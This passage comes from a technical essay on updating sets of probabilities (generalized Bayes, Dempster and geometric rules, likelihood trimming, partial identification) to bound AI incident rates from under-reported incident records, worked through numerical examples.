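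The proof of equality also requires the set of likelihoods to include the curve that follows H where A is true and G where A is false. The set includes this curve if the detection rate may take a different value for each possible incident rate. In the running example, the detection rate is unknown but the same for every incident rate, so the set does not include the curve.

A case with two possible incident rates shows the difference. Suppose λ is either 0.1 or 0.3, with prior probability 0.5 each, and the three reports and the detection range are unchanged. With a single prior, concavity holds automatically. The likelihood of the higher rate is greatest at d = 0.1, where it is 0.224. The likelihood of the lower rate is smallest at d = 0.05, where it is 0.0126. From these two values, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.224/(0.224 + 0.0126), or about 0.95, on the probability of the higher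 rate. But d cannot be 0.1 and 0.05 at once. When both likelihoods use the same d, the ratio of the higher rate's likelihood to the lower rate's is 27 exp(−20d). This ratio is greatest at d = 0.05, so the true upper bound is 0.91.

Other work on such sets states the condition explicitly. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) calls a set *uncorrelated* if the likelihood for each hypothesis can be chosen independently, and computes the bounds from separate extremes only for uncorrelated sets with two hypotheses. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) uses a similar two-part formula and notes that, in its models, minimising one part does not interfere with maximising the other.

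For an incident record, the formula of Caprio and colleagues gives a safe outer bound and a grid search gives an inner one, so the right answer lies between them. The outer bound can be the better answer if the detection rate depends on the incident rate, for example because many incidents would make the press lose interest or lead a company to open a reporting line. In that case, an analyst who assumes a single d is too confident.

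### Two rival rules

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares the generalized Bayes rule with two other ways to update a set of probabilities. *Dempster's rule* computes an upper probability for A by dividing the highest probability of "A and the observation" by the highest probability of the observation. The *geometric rule* computes a lower probability for A by dividing the lowest probability of "A and the observation" by the lowest probability of the observation. Each rule's other bound is 1 minus the result of the same calculation for "not A". Neither rule requires the numerator and denominator to come from the same distribution.

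In an invented example, an analyst assigns a probability of 0.2 to an incident happening during the coming week of use. The detection rate, d, is between 0.05 and 0.5, false reports do not occur, and the week passes without a report. The probability of an incident with no report is 0.2(1 − d), which lies between 0.10 and 0.19. The probability of no report, whether or not an incident happens, is 1 − 0.2d, which lies between 0.90 and 0.99.

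| Rule | Lower probability of an incident | Upper probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 | 0.19/0.99 = 0.19 |
| Dempster | 1 − 0.80/0.99 = 0.19 | 0.19/0.99 = 0.19 |
| Geometric | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 | 1 − 0.80/0.90 = 0.11 |

The two rival rules each give a single number, and the numbers differ. Although the analyst had no evidence for either detection rate, Dempster's rule in effect uses d = 0.05, which makes silence most probable, and the geometric rule uses d = 0.5, which makes it least probable.

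Gong and Meng use a puzzle to show how badly updating with a set of likelihoods can go. A lottery has chosen one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, for parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C was chosen, the guard had to name B. If A was chosen, the guard could name either B or C, and nobody knows how he decides. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. The probability that A lives is then δ/(1 + δ), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. In a reporting problem, δ corresponds to the unknown detection rate.

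The generalized Bayes rule gives the whole interval from 0 to 1/2, Dempster's rule gives 1/2, and the geometric rule gives 0. By symmetry, each rule would give the same answer if the guard had named C. So a prisoner who follows Dempster's rule knows beforehand that his chance of survival will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard replies. Both updates can't be right, because the guard would have to always name B when free to choose and also always name C.

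Such a prisoner will accept bets that lose money in every case. Before the guard speaks, he values a ticket that pays 1 if A lives at 1/3, so he will sell one for 0.40. Afterwards he values it at 1/2, so he will buy it back for 0.45. He loses 0.05 whoever gets the parole. Gong and Meng call this a *sure loss*, and the geometric rule also produces one, in the opposite direction. They prove that the generalized Bayes rule never does. However, its interval can be wide. It always contains the intervals from both other rules, and in the puzzle it widens the prisoner's initial 1/3 into a range whichever name he hears, an effect known as dilation.

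Their comparison also covers sets of priors that are *vacuous* about A, meaning that the probability of A can be anything from 0 to 1. Under both the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after the data, however strong they are, because the set includes priors of 0 and 1, which Bayes' rule cannot change. Dempster's rule is the only one of the three rules that can narrow a vacuous interval, but it can incur a sure loss. In the running example, the limits of 1 and 100 on b are therefore part of the evidence, and the experts have to be able to defend them.

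### When nothing is known about why data are missing

The detection range is itself a substantial assumption, and an analyst may have no grounds for choosing one. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon consider how to update without assuming anything about the process that hides observations. Their opening example is a disease that affects 1 percent of patients and a test that is never wrong, but the patient's test result is missing. If results go missing equally often whether positive or negative, a condition statisticians call *missing at random*, the probability of no disease is 0.99. But if only negative results go missing, the patient is certainly healthy, and if only positive ones do, the patient is certainly ill. Without any knowledge of the process, the probability of no disease can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

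Their *conservative updating rule* turns this into a procedure. Fill in the missing values in every possible way, compute the posterior for each completed version, and report the lowest and the highest:

lower bound for A = min over r of P(A | e, r)

Here e stands for the observed values and r for one possible combination of values for the rest. The rule follows from the same theory as the generalized Bayes rule when the set contains every process that could have hidden the data. De Cooman and Zaffalon note that further knowledge about that process can refine the result but never contradict it.

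Suppose a log of 100 complaints about an AI system has a field for whether harm occurred. Reviewers filled in "yes" for 3 and "no" for 57, and left 40 blank. If the 40 answers are missing at random, the share of harmful cases is about 3/60, or 5 percent. If nothing is known about the blanks, the share lies between 3 and 43 percent.

Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, regard missing at random as the most optimistic assumption and conservative updating as the most pessimistic. They object that conservative updating makes an analyst treat the cause of every gap as unknown, even when it is known. They also note that it was built for expert systems with finitely many possibilities, so it does not cover estimating a continuous quantity such as an incident rate. Their own rule separates data missing at random from data missing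 for unknown reasons, and fills in only the second group in every possible way. If a server fault unrelated to harm had wiped 30 of the 40 blanks, the analyst could discard those and consider only the other 10. The share would lie between 3/70 and 13/70, or about 4 to 19 percent.

An incident record is less informative than this log because it has no blanks to mark unreported incidents, which could have happened in any hour without a report. Without any assumption about reporting, the three entries show that at least three incidents happened but set no useful upper limit. If we keep the counting model but let d be anything above 0 and up to 1, the posterior means run from 4/200 = 0.02 to just under 4/1 = 4. This is a 200-fold spread, twice the spread before the data. Even a rough detection range helps considerably, since restricting d to between 0.05 and 0.5 reduces the spread from 200 to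 25.

### Is the generalized Bayes rule too cautious?

The objection to a rule that keeps every possibility is that it will often fail to learn what the data plainly show. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) makes this objection most strongly for the vacuous prior, where it calls the rule "practically useless". It adds that the rule can never guarantee in advance that the interval will narrow, and tends to widen it. The paper also describes a solution that Walley published in 2002, though it requires putting some prior information back. He mixed a fixed prior with a vacuous set, giving the vacuous part a weight below one half, and the rule then produced informative results with good error rates.

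Walley defends the rule by appealing to *coherence*, the requirement that a person's betting commitments be consistent with one another. He interprets a lower bound as the highest price someone is willing to pay for an uncertain reward. Take a contract that pays an amount equal to λ, at a price of μ, if the record shows exactly three reports, and is otherwise cancelled with no money changing hands. Under the prior with b = 100 and the detection rate d = 0.5, the expected payout is 0.027 if the contract goes ahead. At any higher price, the contract therefore has a negative expected value under at least one member of the analyst's set, so the analyst should not commit to it beforehand.

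Now suppose the same analyst plans to use a bolder rule that sets the lower bound at 0.1 after three reports. He will then pay 0.09 for the contract once he has seen three reports, though he would not promise this in advance. The promise takes effect only if there are three reports, so the two attitudes concern the same deal and contradict each other. De Cooman and Zaffalon report Walley's theorem that only one lower bound avoids such conflicts, provided that every distribution in the set gives the observation a probability above some fixed positive number. That bound is the price μ at which the lowest expected value of the conditional contract is zero, and it equals the lowest value obtained by updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that this zero-value condition remains necessary under two weaker notions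 of consistency, although it may then no longer determine a single bound.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the bounds can be interpreted as betting prices. Gong and Meng observe that if they are prices, a sure loss is intolerable, but a widening interval does no harm because it only means declining some bets. If the bounds are instead meant to close in on an unknown true value, a widening interval defeats the purpose, and a sure loss may not matter. An analyst estimating an incident rate is closer to the second case.

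A simpler argument for the rule, however, does not involve bets. The analyst believes that one prior and one detection rate in the sets are adequate but cannot tell which. For each pair, Bayes' rule gives the right answer if that pair is the adequate one. Leaving a pair out means claiming to know that it is wrong, which requires a reason, such as a poor fit to the data. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) studies rules that lie between updating everything and keeping only what fits the observation best. In the running example, though, the caution comes from a pair that fits well. The pair behind the upper bound, b = 1 and d = 0.05, gave three reports a probability of 0.096, close to the highest value that any pair achieves.

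Cautious updating also has no disadvantage when its wide bounds are enough for a decision, as they were for the regulator with a fixed limit in the previous section. In the prisoners' puzzle, suppose A may exchange fates with C after the guard has named B. A's chance of living is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2, so Gong and Meng recommend the exchange without reservation. De Cooman and Zaffalon, who analyse the equivalent puzzle about a game show with three doors, are more reserved. Switching gains nothing if the host always opens this particular door when he has a choice, so they find no strict preference for it, although the contestant should switch in return for any payment, however small. On both accounts, switching cannot lower the chance of winning, however the guard or the host chooses. In the running example, a regulator could decide whenever the limit for the mean lies above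 0.67 or below 0.027.

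## Whether the record can reveal its own detection rate

The highest estimate in the running example, 0.67 incidents per million hours, comes from a detection rate d of 0.05. An analyst who could show that such a low rate is improbable, or that it explains the record badly, would get a narrower interval without collecting new data. A Bayesian can try to show that the rate is improbable by putting a single probability distribution over d and averaging the results. Economists have developed a test for poor fit, which discards any likelihood under which the observed data would have been too improbable. With either method, the narrower interval is justified only if the record contains information about d.

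A single count cannot reveal the detection rate, because it depends only on λd, the incident rate multiplied by the detection rate. Slater and Bebeziqi showed that the pattern of counts over time can carry information about reporting when one case leads to the next, but Bracher and Held show that this information can be very weak. For any under-reported series in their epidemic models, and any higher reporting probability, they can find a second model with the same mean, variance and correlation over time. The two models fit practically equally well, so the counts generally cannot give the reporting probability unless outside knowledge fixes one of the other parameters.

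### A single prior on the detection rate

Suppose the analyst gives λ a prior proportional to 1/λ, which treats the range from 0.01 to 0.1 as just as probable as the range from 0.1 to 1. The detection rate has its own prior g(d), independent of λ. To update g(d), Bayes' rule needs the probability of k reports for each value of d, averaged over λ:

∫ (λdE)ᵏ exp(−λdE)/k! × (1/λ) dλ

Now write u for λdE. Since dλ/λ equals du/u, the integral becomes

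∫ uᵏ⁻¹ exp(−u)/k! du = (k − 1)!/k! = 1/k

The detection rate has dropped out. With three reports the result is 1/3 for every d, so Bayes' rule multiplies g(d) by the same number everywhere, and rescaling gives back g(d) exactly. (The prior 1/λ has infinite total weight, so the calculation needs at least one report.)

For any fixed d, the posterior for λ is a gamma distribution with shape 3, rate 100d and mean 0.03/d. The overall mean is therefore 0.03 times the average of 1/d under the analyst's prior. If the prior is uniform between 0.05 and 0.5, that average is ln(10)/0.45 = 5.12, and the mean incident rate is 0.15. If the prior is uniform over the logarithm of d, the average is 18/ln(10) = 7.82, and the mean is 0.23. A prior that is uniform over 1/d gives a mean of 0.33. Without any distribution over d, the mean can be anything from 0.06 to 0.6. The largest mean under the three priors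 is more than twice the smallest, and more reports would not change the ratios between them.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, states the general principle that if every prior in a set assigns the same probabilities to the possible data, no data will change a probability distribution over the set.

With a different prior on λ, the distribution over d does move, but only because the analyst is comparing the count with a prior guess about λ. Under the gamma prior with b = 10, three reports are most probable when d is 0.3, so Bayes' rule shifts probability towards 0.3. That prior has a mean of 0.1 incidents per million hours, or ten incidents over the whole exposure, and three reports out of ten incidents is a detection rate of 0.3.

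A Bayesian can reply that nobody is wholly ignorant about d, and that leaving out a reasonable judgement is also a mistake. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends the single prior on the grounds that the data locate the region of possible values, the prior adds knowledge about the values within it, and useful prior knowledge improves the inference.

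The lower end of the detection range came from multiplying the lowest values for six stages, and all six are unlikely to be that low at once. If the analyst treats the six stage rates as independent, each spread evenly on a log scale across its range, about 95 percent of the probability falls between d = 0.085 and d = 0.30. This corresponds to incident rates from 0.10 to 0.35 instead of 0.06 to 0.6.

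This large gain depends on the errors in the six ranges being independent. If the same experts guessed all six, an expert who overestimates the chance that an incident is noticed probably also overestimates the chance that it is disclosed. If the errors are perfectly correlated, d is uniform on a log scale across the whole range, and nearly all of the gain disappears. The analyst cannot tell from the record which assumption is better. The Bayesian is right that the analyst can still make a judgement, but the analyst has to defend it with evidence from outside the record.

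### Intervals that are too narrow

A single prior also affects the width of the interval around the mean. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) compared the interval that a Bayesian would report with the identified set, which contains the values that would remain possible with unlimited data of the same kind. In large samples, the shortest Bayesian intervals leave out part of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

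In the running example, if there were so much exposure that the analyst knew the report rate λd to be exactly 0.03, the identified set for λ would run from 0.06 to 0.6. With a uniform prior on d, low values of λ are much more probable than high ones, and the shortest 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.41. If the true detection rate were 0.06, the true incident rate would be 0.5, which is outside that interval, and more data would not extend the interval to include it.

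The interval is correct as a statement of belief, because the prior gave detection rates below 0.0725 a probability of only 5 percent. A reader would be wrong to take it as a statement of what the data have excluded, because they exclude nothing between 0.41 and 0.6.

### One prior for what the data can identify

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into a part that the data can revise and a part that they cannot. In an incident record, the data can revise beliefs about the report rate λd, but not beliefs about d given that rate. The analyst therefore uses one prior for the report rate, combines it with every possible distribution for d within its range, and applies the generalized Bayes rule to all the combinations.

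With a prior proportional to 1/(λd), the posterior for the report rate is a gamma distribution with shape 3 and rate 100, so its mean is 0.03. Dividing that mean by the two ends of the detection range gives means for the incident rate λ from 0.06 to 0.6. λ is certain to exceed 0.1 only if the report rate exceeds 0.05, which has posterior probability 0.12. It can exceed 0.1 whenever the report rate exceeds 0.005, which has probability 0.99. These are the lower and upper probabilities that λ exceeds 0.1, whatever one believes about d within the range. The single priors above give 0.52 (uniform over d) and 0.69 (uniform over its logarithm).

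Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting the results from a single prior alongside those from many priors, so that readers can separate the contribution of the data from that of the unrevisable prior. They do not argue that everyone should prefer many priors to one. They leave the choice of prior for the report rate to the analyst, because its influence disappears as data accumulate. With only three reports, that prior still matters, which is a reason to vary it as well.

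Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a model of how monetary policy affects the economy, and the results show how much can depend on the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Economists often identify such models by restricting only the signs of certain effects. Giacomini and Kitagawa found that these restrictions alone provided little information, so the usual Bayesian conclusions came largely from the prior. Their 90 percent intervals that hold for every prior all included zero. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes the same result in several applications. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the method to decisions, because a policy rule based on a single prior depends on that prior's unrevisable part even with unlimited data.

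Admitting every distribution for d can be too cautious for an analyst who knows something about d. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, observe that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both misrepresent what a researcher knows. They instead start from a benchmark distribution and admit all others within a chosen distance of it. A distance of zero gives the single prior, and larger distances approach complete ambiguity. An analyst could use the independent-stages distribution as the benchmark and choose the distance based on how much the stage guesses might share an error.

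Adding knowledge to the set of priors in other ways can make a decision maker expect new evidence to worsen the worst case, as an example from Lim shows. A perfectly reliable study will find that a policy's effect in one population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population may differ from the study's by up to 1 in either direction. Suppose the decision maker also believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average. Before the study, the expected effect there is zero under every prior in the set. Afterward, the worst case is −3 if the study finds −2, and +1 if it finds +2. These average −1, so the decision maker can predict that reading the study will lower the worst-case expected effect by 1 on average.

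Under the belief about the average, an effect of −3 in one case requires +3 in the other, but planning for the worst after each result ignores this link. Lim proves that the mismatch disappears exactly when the set of priors combines a single prior for what the data can identify with a separate, freely chosen set of distributions for each value of what the data can identify. Complete ambiguity has this form, and so does the alternative of Giacomini and colleagues. A set required to make d average 0.2 over all possible report rates would not. Lim assumes that all the priors predict the same data, which is not true of the running example's original set, whose priors predicted anything from 0.05 to 50 reports.

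### Discarding explanations that fit badly

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) approaches the problem through the likelihoods. It begins with an urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball. All a person knows about the other four is that they include at least one of each colour, so between one and three of them are black. The person repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back.

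In one version, the urn stays the same throughout. In the other, the coin ball keeps its colour, but before every draw a new administrator, who doesn't know the earlier urns or draws, replaces the other four balls. The two situations are identical before the first draw, and the lowest probability of drawing black is 0.3 in both. After one black draw, the lowest probability of a second is 0.33 for the fixed urn and 0.31 for the changing urns (with a lenient version of the test described below). The first draw is better evidence about the second when the same urn is used again. In the long run, the person learns the fixed urn's composition from the share of black draws, but never learns what the next administrator will do.

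Epstein and Schneider model the fixed urn with a set of priors and one likelihood, and the changing urns with one prior and a set of likelihoods. The coin ball corresponds to the incident rate, and the other four balls correspond to the detection rate.

For the changing urns, they define a *theory* as a prior together with one likelihood for each past draw. A theory survives if

probability of the data under the theory ≥ α × highest probability under any theory

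The threshold α is greater than 0 and at most 1. At α = 1 only the best-fitting theories survive, and at lower values more theories do. The person updates each surviving theory by Bayes' rule, then repeats the test from the beginning after every draw, so a discarded theory can return. The test applies only to explanations of past draws, so every likelihood in the set remains possible for the next one.

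Suppose three-fifths of the draws are black. The model then gives these probabilities that the coin ball is black:

| Threshold α | After 5 draws (3 black) | After 20 draws (12 black) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 to 0.82 | 0.11 to 0.99 |
| No test | 0.37 to 0.82 | 0.11 to 0.998 |

More draws narrow the interval if α is 0.1 but make it much wider if α is 0.001, because a longer record allows more extreme explanations. For example, all twelve black balls may have come from urns in which only one of the four other balls was black, in which case the coin ball is almost certainly black. After five draws, the same kind of explanation gives less reason to think the coin ball is black, because only three black balls have been drawn. With any α above zero, a long enough record eventually makes the extreme explanations fail the test, and the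 interval narrows again.

Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this narrowing is complete. For each possible value θ of the fixed feature, define

F(θ) = Σ φ(s) log[max ℓ(s | θ)]

Here φ(s) is the long-run share of draws with outcome s, and the maximum is over the set of likelihoods ℓ, separately for each outcome. F(θ) is the best average fit that θ can achieve. There must be finitely many possible outcomes and values of θ, and every likelihood must give every outcome a positive probability. The theorem then requires that:

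1. the share of each outcome settles down in the long run;
2. exactly one value, θ*, maximises F;
3. at least one prior gives θ* a positive probability;
4. some fixed positive number exists such that every prior gives θ* either zero probability or at least that number.

Under these conditions, every surviving posterior converges on θ*, and α affects only the speed of convergence. In the urn example, the person becomes sure that the coin ball is black if more than half of the draws are black. Even then, the probability that the next draw is black could be anywhere from 2/5 to 4/5.

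The theorem does not guarantee that θ* is correct. A white coin ball with three black balls beside it in every urn also produces three-fifths black draws. Epstein and Schneider's test rejects that explanation as improbable, so a person who faced such urns would become certain of the wrong colour. This happens because the maximum in F lets the likelihood depend on the outcome, as if each administrator had put in three black balls just before a black draw and only one just before a white draw. When the likelihood can be chosen this way, a black coin ball fits better whenever most draws are black.

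Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, found another fault. In one example, an urn holds one black ball, one white ball and a third of unknown colour, and α is 0.8. After one black draw, the test discards every prior that gives the third ball less than a 60 percent chance of being black, including the even prior. The lowest probability of another black draw is then 7/12, or 0.58. For an urn whose third ball was chosen by a fair coin, the probability is 5/9, or 0.56. A cautious person, who judges each bet by its lowest probability, would therefore rather bet on black from the first urn, although less is known about it. Setting α below 0.75 avoids this after one draw, but Heyen proves that for every α above zero there are urns and sequences of draws that produce the same result. The lower end of a trimmed interval may therefore be less cautious than the answer from one neutral prior.

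### The test on three reports

In the running example, with the single prior b = 10 and a detection rate that stays constant over the whole exposure, the probability of three reports is 10(100d)³/(10 + 100d)⁴. It peaks at 0.105 when d = 0.3 and falls to 0.025 at d = 0.05. With α = 0.5, a detection rate is kept if it gives the record a probability of at least 0.053, which excludes every d below about 0.085. The upper bound on the mean therefore falls from 4/15 = 0.27 to 4/18.5 = 0.22. The lower bound stays at 0.067 because d = 0.5 fits the record nearly as well as d = 0.3.

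The same test gives quite different results for other priors from the experts' set.

| Prior | Surviving detection rates | Means before the test | Means after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.078 to 0.67 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| b = 10 | 0.085 to 0.5 | 0.067 to 0.27 | 0.067 to 0.22 |
| b = 100 | 0.34 to 0.5 | 0.027 to 0.038 | 0.027 to 0.030 |

The narrowing of the range of detection rates comes entirely from the prior on λ. Three reports suggest that hardly any incidents were reported if the expert expected about a hundred (b = 1), but that reporting is as good as the range allows if the expert expected one (b = 100). These two experts keep opposite ends of the range, with no overlap. Under the prior 1/λ, every detection rate gives the same result, 1/3, so none is excluded even at α = 1.

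Testing all the experts' priors together, with α = 0.5, rules out no detection rate, because each one survives in combination with some prior. The upper bound remains 0.67. Only the lower bound changes, rising from 0.027 to 0.037, because the test discards pairs of prior and detection rate that predicted far fewer than three reports. This is a legitimate use of the test, since the data do carry information about the report rate.

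More exposure does not help, because an incident record with a constant detection rate fails condition 2 of the theorem. Every incident rate from 0.06 to 0.6 fits a long-run report rate of 0.03 equally well, so no single incident rate fits best.

If the detection rate may change from hour to hour, as the urns change from draw to draw, the record fits best with an incident rate of 0.6, the highest in the range, even if the true rate is 0.06 and half of all incidents are reported throughout. This happens because d is chosen in hindsight, at 0.5 in the hours that produced a report and 0.05 in all the others. With b = 10 and α = 0.5, the test gives means from 0.224 to 0.267 if the detection rate may vary, and from 0.067 to 0.216 if it is constant. An analyst can therefore get two intervals that don't overlap from the same prior, threshold and three reports.

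### Why two people may never agree

According to a common argument that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, people with different priors will eventually agree if they see the same informative data and none of them has ruled out the truth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can fail if people are even slightly unsure how the data arise.

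Two people want to know whether the state of the world is A or B, and both see the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. Neither is quite sure how often *a* occurs in each state. Let ρ be the long-run share of *a* signals. A person with prior probabilities π_A and π_B ends up with

probability of A = 1/(1 + (π_B/π_A) × f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ))

where f_A(ρ) is the prior density which that person gave to the share ρ if the state is A, and f_B(ρ) the density if it is B. Unlimited data reveal ρ, but the ratio of the two densities remains a matter of prior opinion.

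To put numbers on their example, suppose the first person starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and the second with 2/3. The first is 99 percent sure that the signals are correct between 74.5 and 75.5 percent of the time, and the second is 99 percent sure that they are correct between 76.5 and 77.5 percent of the time. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals are worthless, in which case every share of *a* signals is equally probable. If 75 percent of the signals turn out to be *a*, the first person becomes practically certain of A. The second did not expect that share in either state, so they conclude that the signals are worthless and stay at 2/3. Beforehand, each was nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

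Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people know how signals arise, some arbitrarily small doubt of this kind produces lasting disagreement. They assume that each person gives a positive density to every possible share in every state. They do not show that every small doubt has this effect. If the density ratios also converge smoothly as the doubt shrinks, agreement survives only when each person's expected share would also convince the other.

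In the main family of examples, whether disagreement lasts depends on how fast the densities fall away from the expected share. It vanishes when the tails are thin, as in the normal distribution, but can persist when they are thick, as in the Pareto distribution. If one person expects the signals to be correct 60 percent of the time and the other expects 80 percent, a Pareto density that falls with the square of the distance leaves their opinions 0.2 apart, even if both began at 1/2. In this family, the gap closes as the two expected shares come together. Opinions that eventually diverge can still stay close for a long time first if the doubt is small enough.

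Throughout, the two people agree about future signals and disagree only about the state behind them. Similarly, experts who read an incident record come to agree on the report rate but keep their own views of d. The detection range limits how far they can disagree about λ. If everyone accepts that d lies between 0.29 and 0.31, a report rate of 0.03 puts λ between 0.097 and 0.103. An expert who is confident that d is below 0.3 will be sure that λ exceeds 0.1, while one who is confident that d is above 0.3 will be sure that it does not. More reports cannot settle this disagreement, but it matters only to a regulator whose limit lies between 0.097 and 0.103.

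## How far a sparse or empty record can narrow the estimate

In the running example, three reports in 100 million hours of use cut the spread of the posterior means from 100 to 25. More use would cut it further, but only to a point. The highest posterior mean is (1 + k)/(1 + 0.05E), from the prior with b = 1 and the lowest detection rate. The lowest is (1 + k)/(100 + 0.5E), from the opposite corner. Dividing the first by the second cancels the count k and leaves

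spread = (100 + 0.5E)/(1 + 0.05E) = 10 + 90/(1 + 0.05E)

The spread depends on the exposure but not on the number of reports. Thirty reports in 100 million hours would have raised both bounds, and an empty record would have lowered both, but in either case the upper bound would still have been 25 times the lower. The last term shrinks as exposure grows but never reaches zero, so the spread always stays above 10, which is the ratio between the two ends of the detection range (0.5/0.05).

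The table assumes that reports keep arriving at 0.03 per million hours. Its last column is for a single expert with b = 10.

| Exposure (million hours) | Reports | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Spread | Spread for b = 10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.67 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.052 | 0.61 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.059 | 0.60 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

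Most of the narrowing happens early. The spread starts at 100 and can fall no lower than 10. Half of that fall happens in the first 20 million hours and five-sixths in the first 100 million, which brings the spread to 25. Halving it again, to 12.5, takes another 600 million hours.

The estimate narrows at first because the experts' disagreement shrinks. The highest estimate comes from the expert with b = 1, whose prior carries only as much weight as one million hours of perfect recording. At the lowest detection rate, 20 million hours of real use carry the same weight, so even a short record soon outweighs that prior. After that, most of the spread comes from uncertainty about detection, which more exposure does not reduce.

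The count cancels only because every prior in the example has shape 1. If the shapes of the experts' priors also varied from 0.5 to 2, the spread would be multiplied by (2 + k)/(0.5 + k). This factor is 4 for an empty record, 1.4 for three reports and nearly 1 for thirty, so a record with few reports would leave a wider interval than a fuller one.

### When more data widen the interval

The formula is also a weighted average of the priors' ratio of 100, with weight 1, and the detection range's ratio of 10, with weight 0.05E. As exposure grows, the spread moves from the first ratio towards the second, regardless of which is larger. If b ran only from 1 to 10, the spread would be 10 at every exposure. With a single prior, the spread starts at 1 and rises towards 10.

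For the expert with b = 10, the spread (the upper end of the range divided by the lower end) is (10 + 0.5E)/(10 + 0.05E). It starts at 1, because the expert begins with a single estimate of 0.1 incidents per million hours, and reaches 4 after 100 million hours, however many incidents are reported. The expert has still learned something, because the initial spread of 1 reflected only one person's opinion. An expert with b = 100 starts with an equally precise estimate of 0.01, but after 10 billion hours and 300 reports, that expert's estimates run from 0.059 to 0.50, all far above the starting figure. It would therefore be a mistake to prefer an estimate for its narrow interval without checking whether the narrowness came from the record or the prior.

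### A record with no reports

If the record is empty, the likelihood is exp(−λdE), the probability that no incident was reported. When every incident enters the record, this probability is 5 percent if the incident rate λ is about 3/E, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this upper limit of 3/E the *rule of three*. For 100 million hours, the limit is 0.03 incidents per million hours.

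With incomplete recording, the limit becomes 3/(dE), and the cautious choice for d is the lowest detection rate in the range. In the running example, that gives 3/(0.05 × 100) = 0.6 incidents per million hours, twenty times the limit of 0.03 under complete recording. A rate of 0.6 implies an average of sixty incidents over the whole period. If 5% of incidents reach the record, the average number of reports is three, and the chance of an empty record is about 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.03 at this detection rate would take two billion hours without a report.

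The experts' priors change this limit only slightly. After an empty record, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/(b + dE), which ranges from 0.02 to 0.5, and the posterior means range from 0.0067 to 0.17. The empty record lowers the highest mean by a factor of six but the lowest by only a third, because the expert with b = 100 expected at most half a report. A regulator who wants the highest of the 95 percent limits to be below 0.1 would need about 580 million hours without a report, or 29 million if every incident entered the record.

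Readers of real databases are tempted to skip this correction. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the four main problems with raw incident counts. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the database as representative of "public incidents" rather than all known incidents.

Data on self-driving cars show that an empty month in such a database can be weak evidence that no incidents occurred. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which had no self-driving incident in 57 percent of the months from July 2014 to February 2025. They state that California's record had at least one collision in every month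 from January 2019, although they also give the monthly range as 0 to 22.

They then sorted the months into six phases. The first, "No Evidenced Occurrence", means that there is no evidence of incidents, not that none occurred. Over the period both records cover, 54 percent of months fell into this phase on the database's figures and none did on California's. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. The difference between the records does not measure a detection rate, since California collects reports of minor collisions that the database was not meant to cover. But someone who relied on the database alone would have seen mostly empty months even though collisions were continuing.

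### When the lowest detection rate is zero

An empty record lowers the upper bound only if the lowest possible detection rate is above zero. Suppose the detection rate d could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If d = 0, the record will be empty whatever the incident rate, so an empty record is no evidence against a high rate. The highest posterior mean therefore stays at 1, the starting value for the expert with b = 1, whether the record covers 100 million hours or 100 billion.

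Three reports raise the upper bound from 1 to 4, because they rule out a detection rate of exactly zero but not one just above it. The pairs of prior and detection rate that produce this bound fit the record very badly. With b = 1 and d = 0.0001, for example, the probability of three reports is about one in a million. Epstein and Schneider's test with a threshold of 0.5 would discard such pairs and lower the bound to about 2.2, which is still above the starting value of 1.

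For some harms, a lowest detection rate near zero is realistic. Jiao and colleagues name dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation as harms to children that rarely produce a distinct event to report. Every incident in their collection came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. For harms of this kind, a long record without reports gives no reason to lower the upper bound, so the analyst needs other evidence.

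### Reports that have not arrived yet

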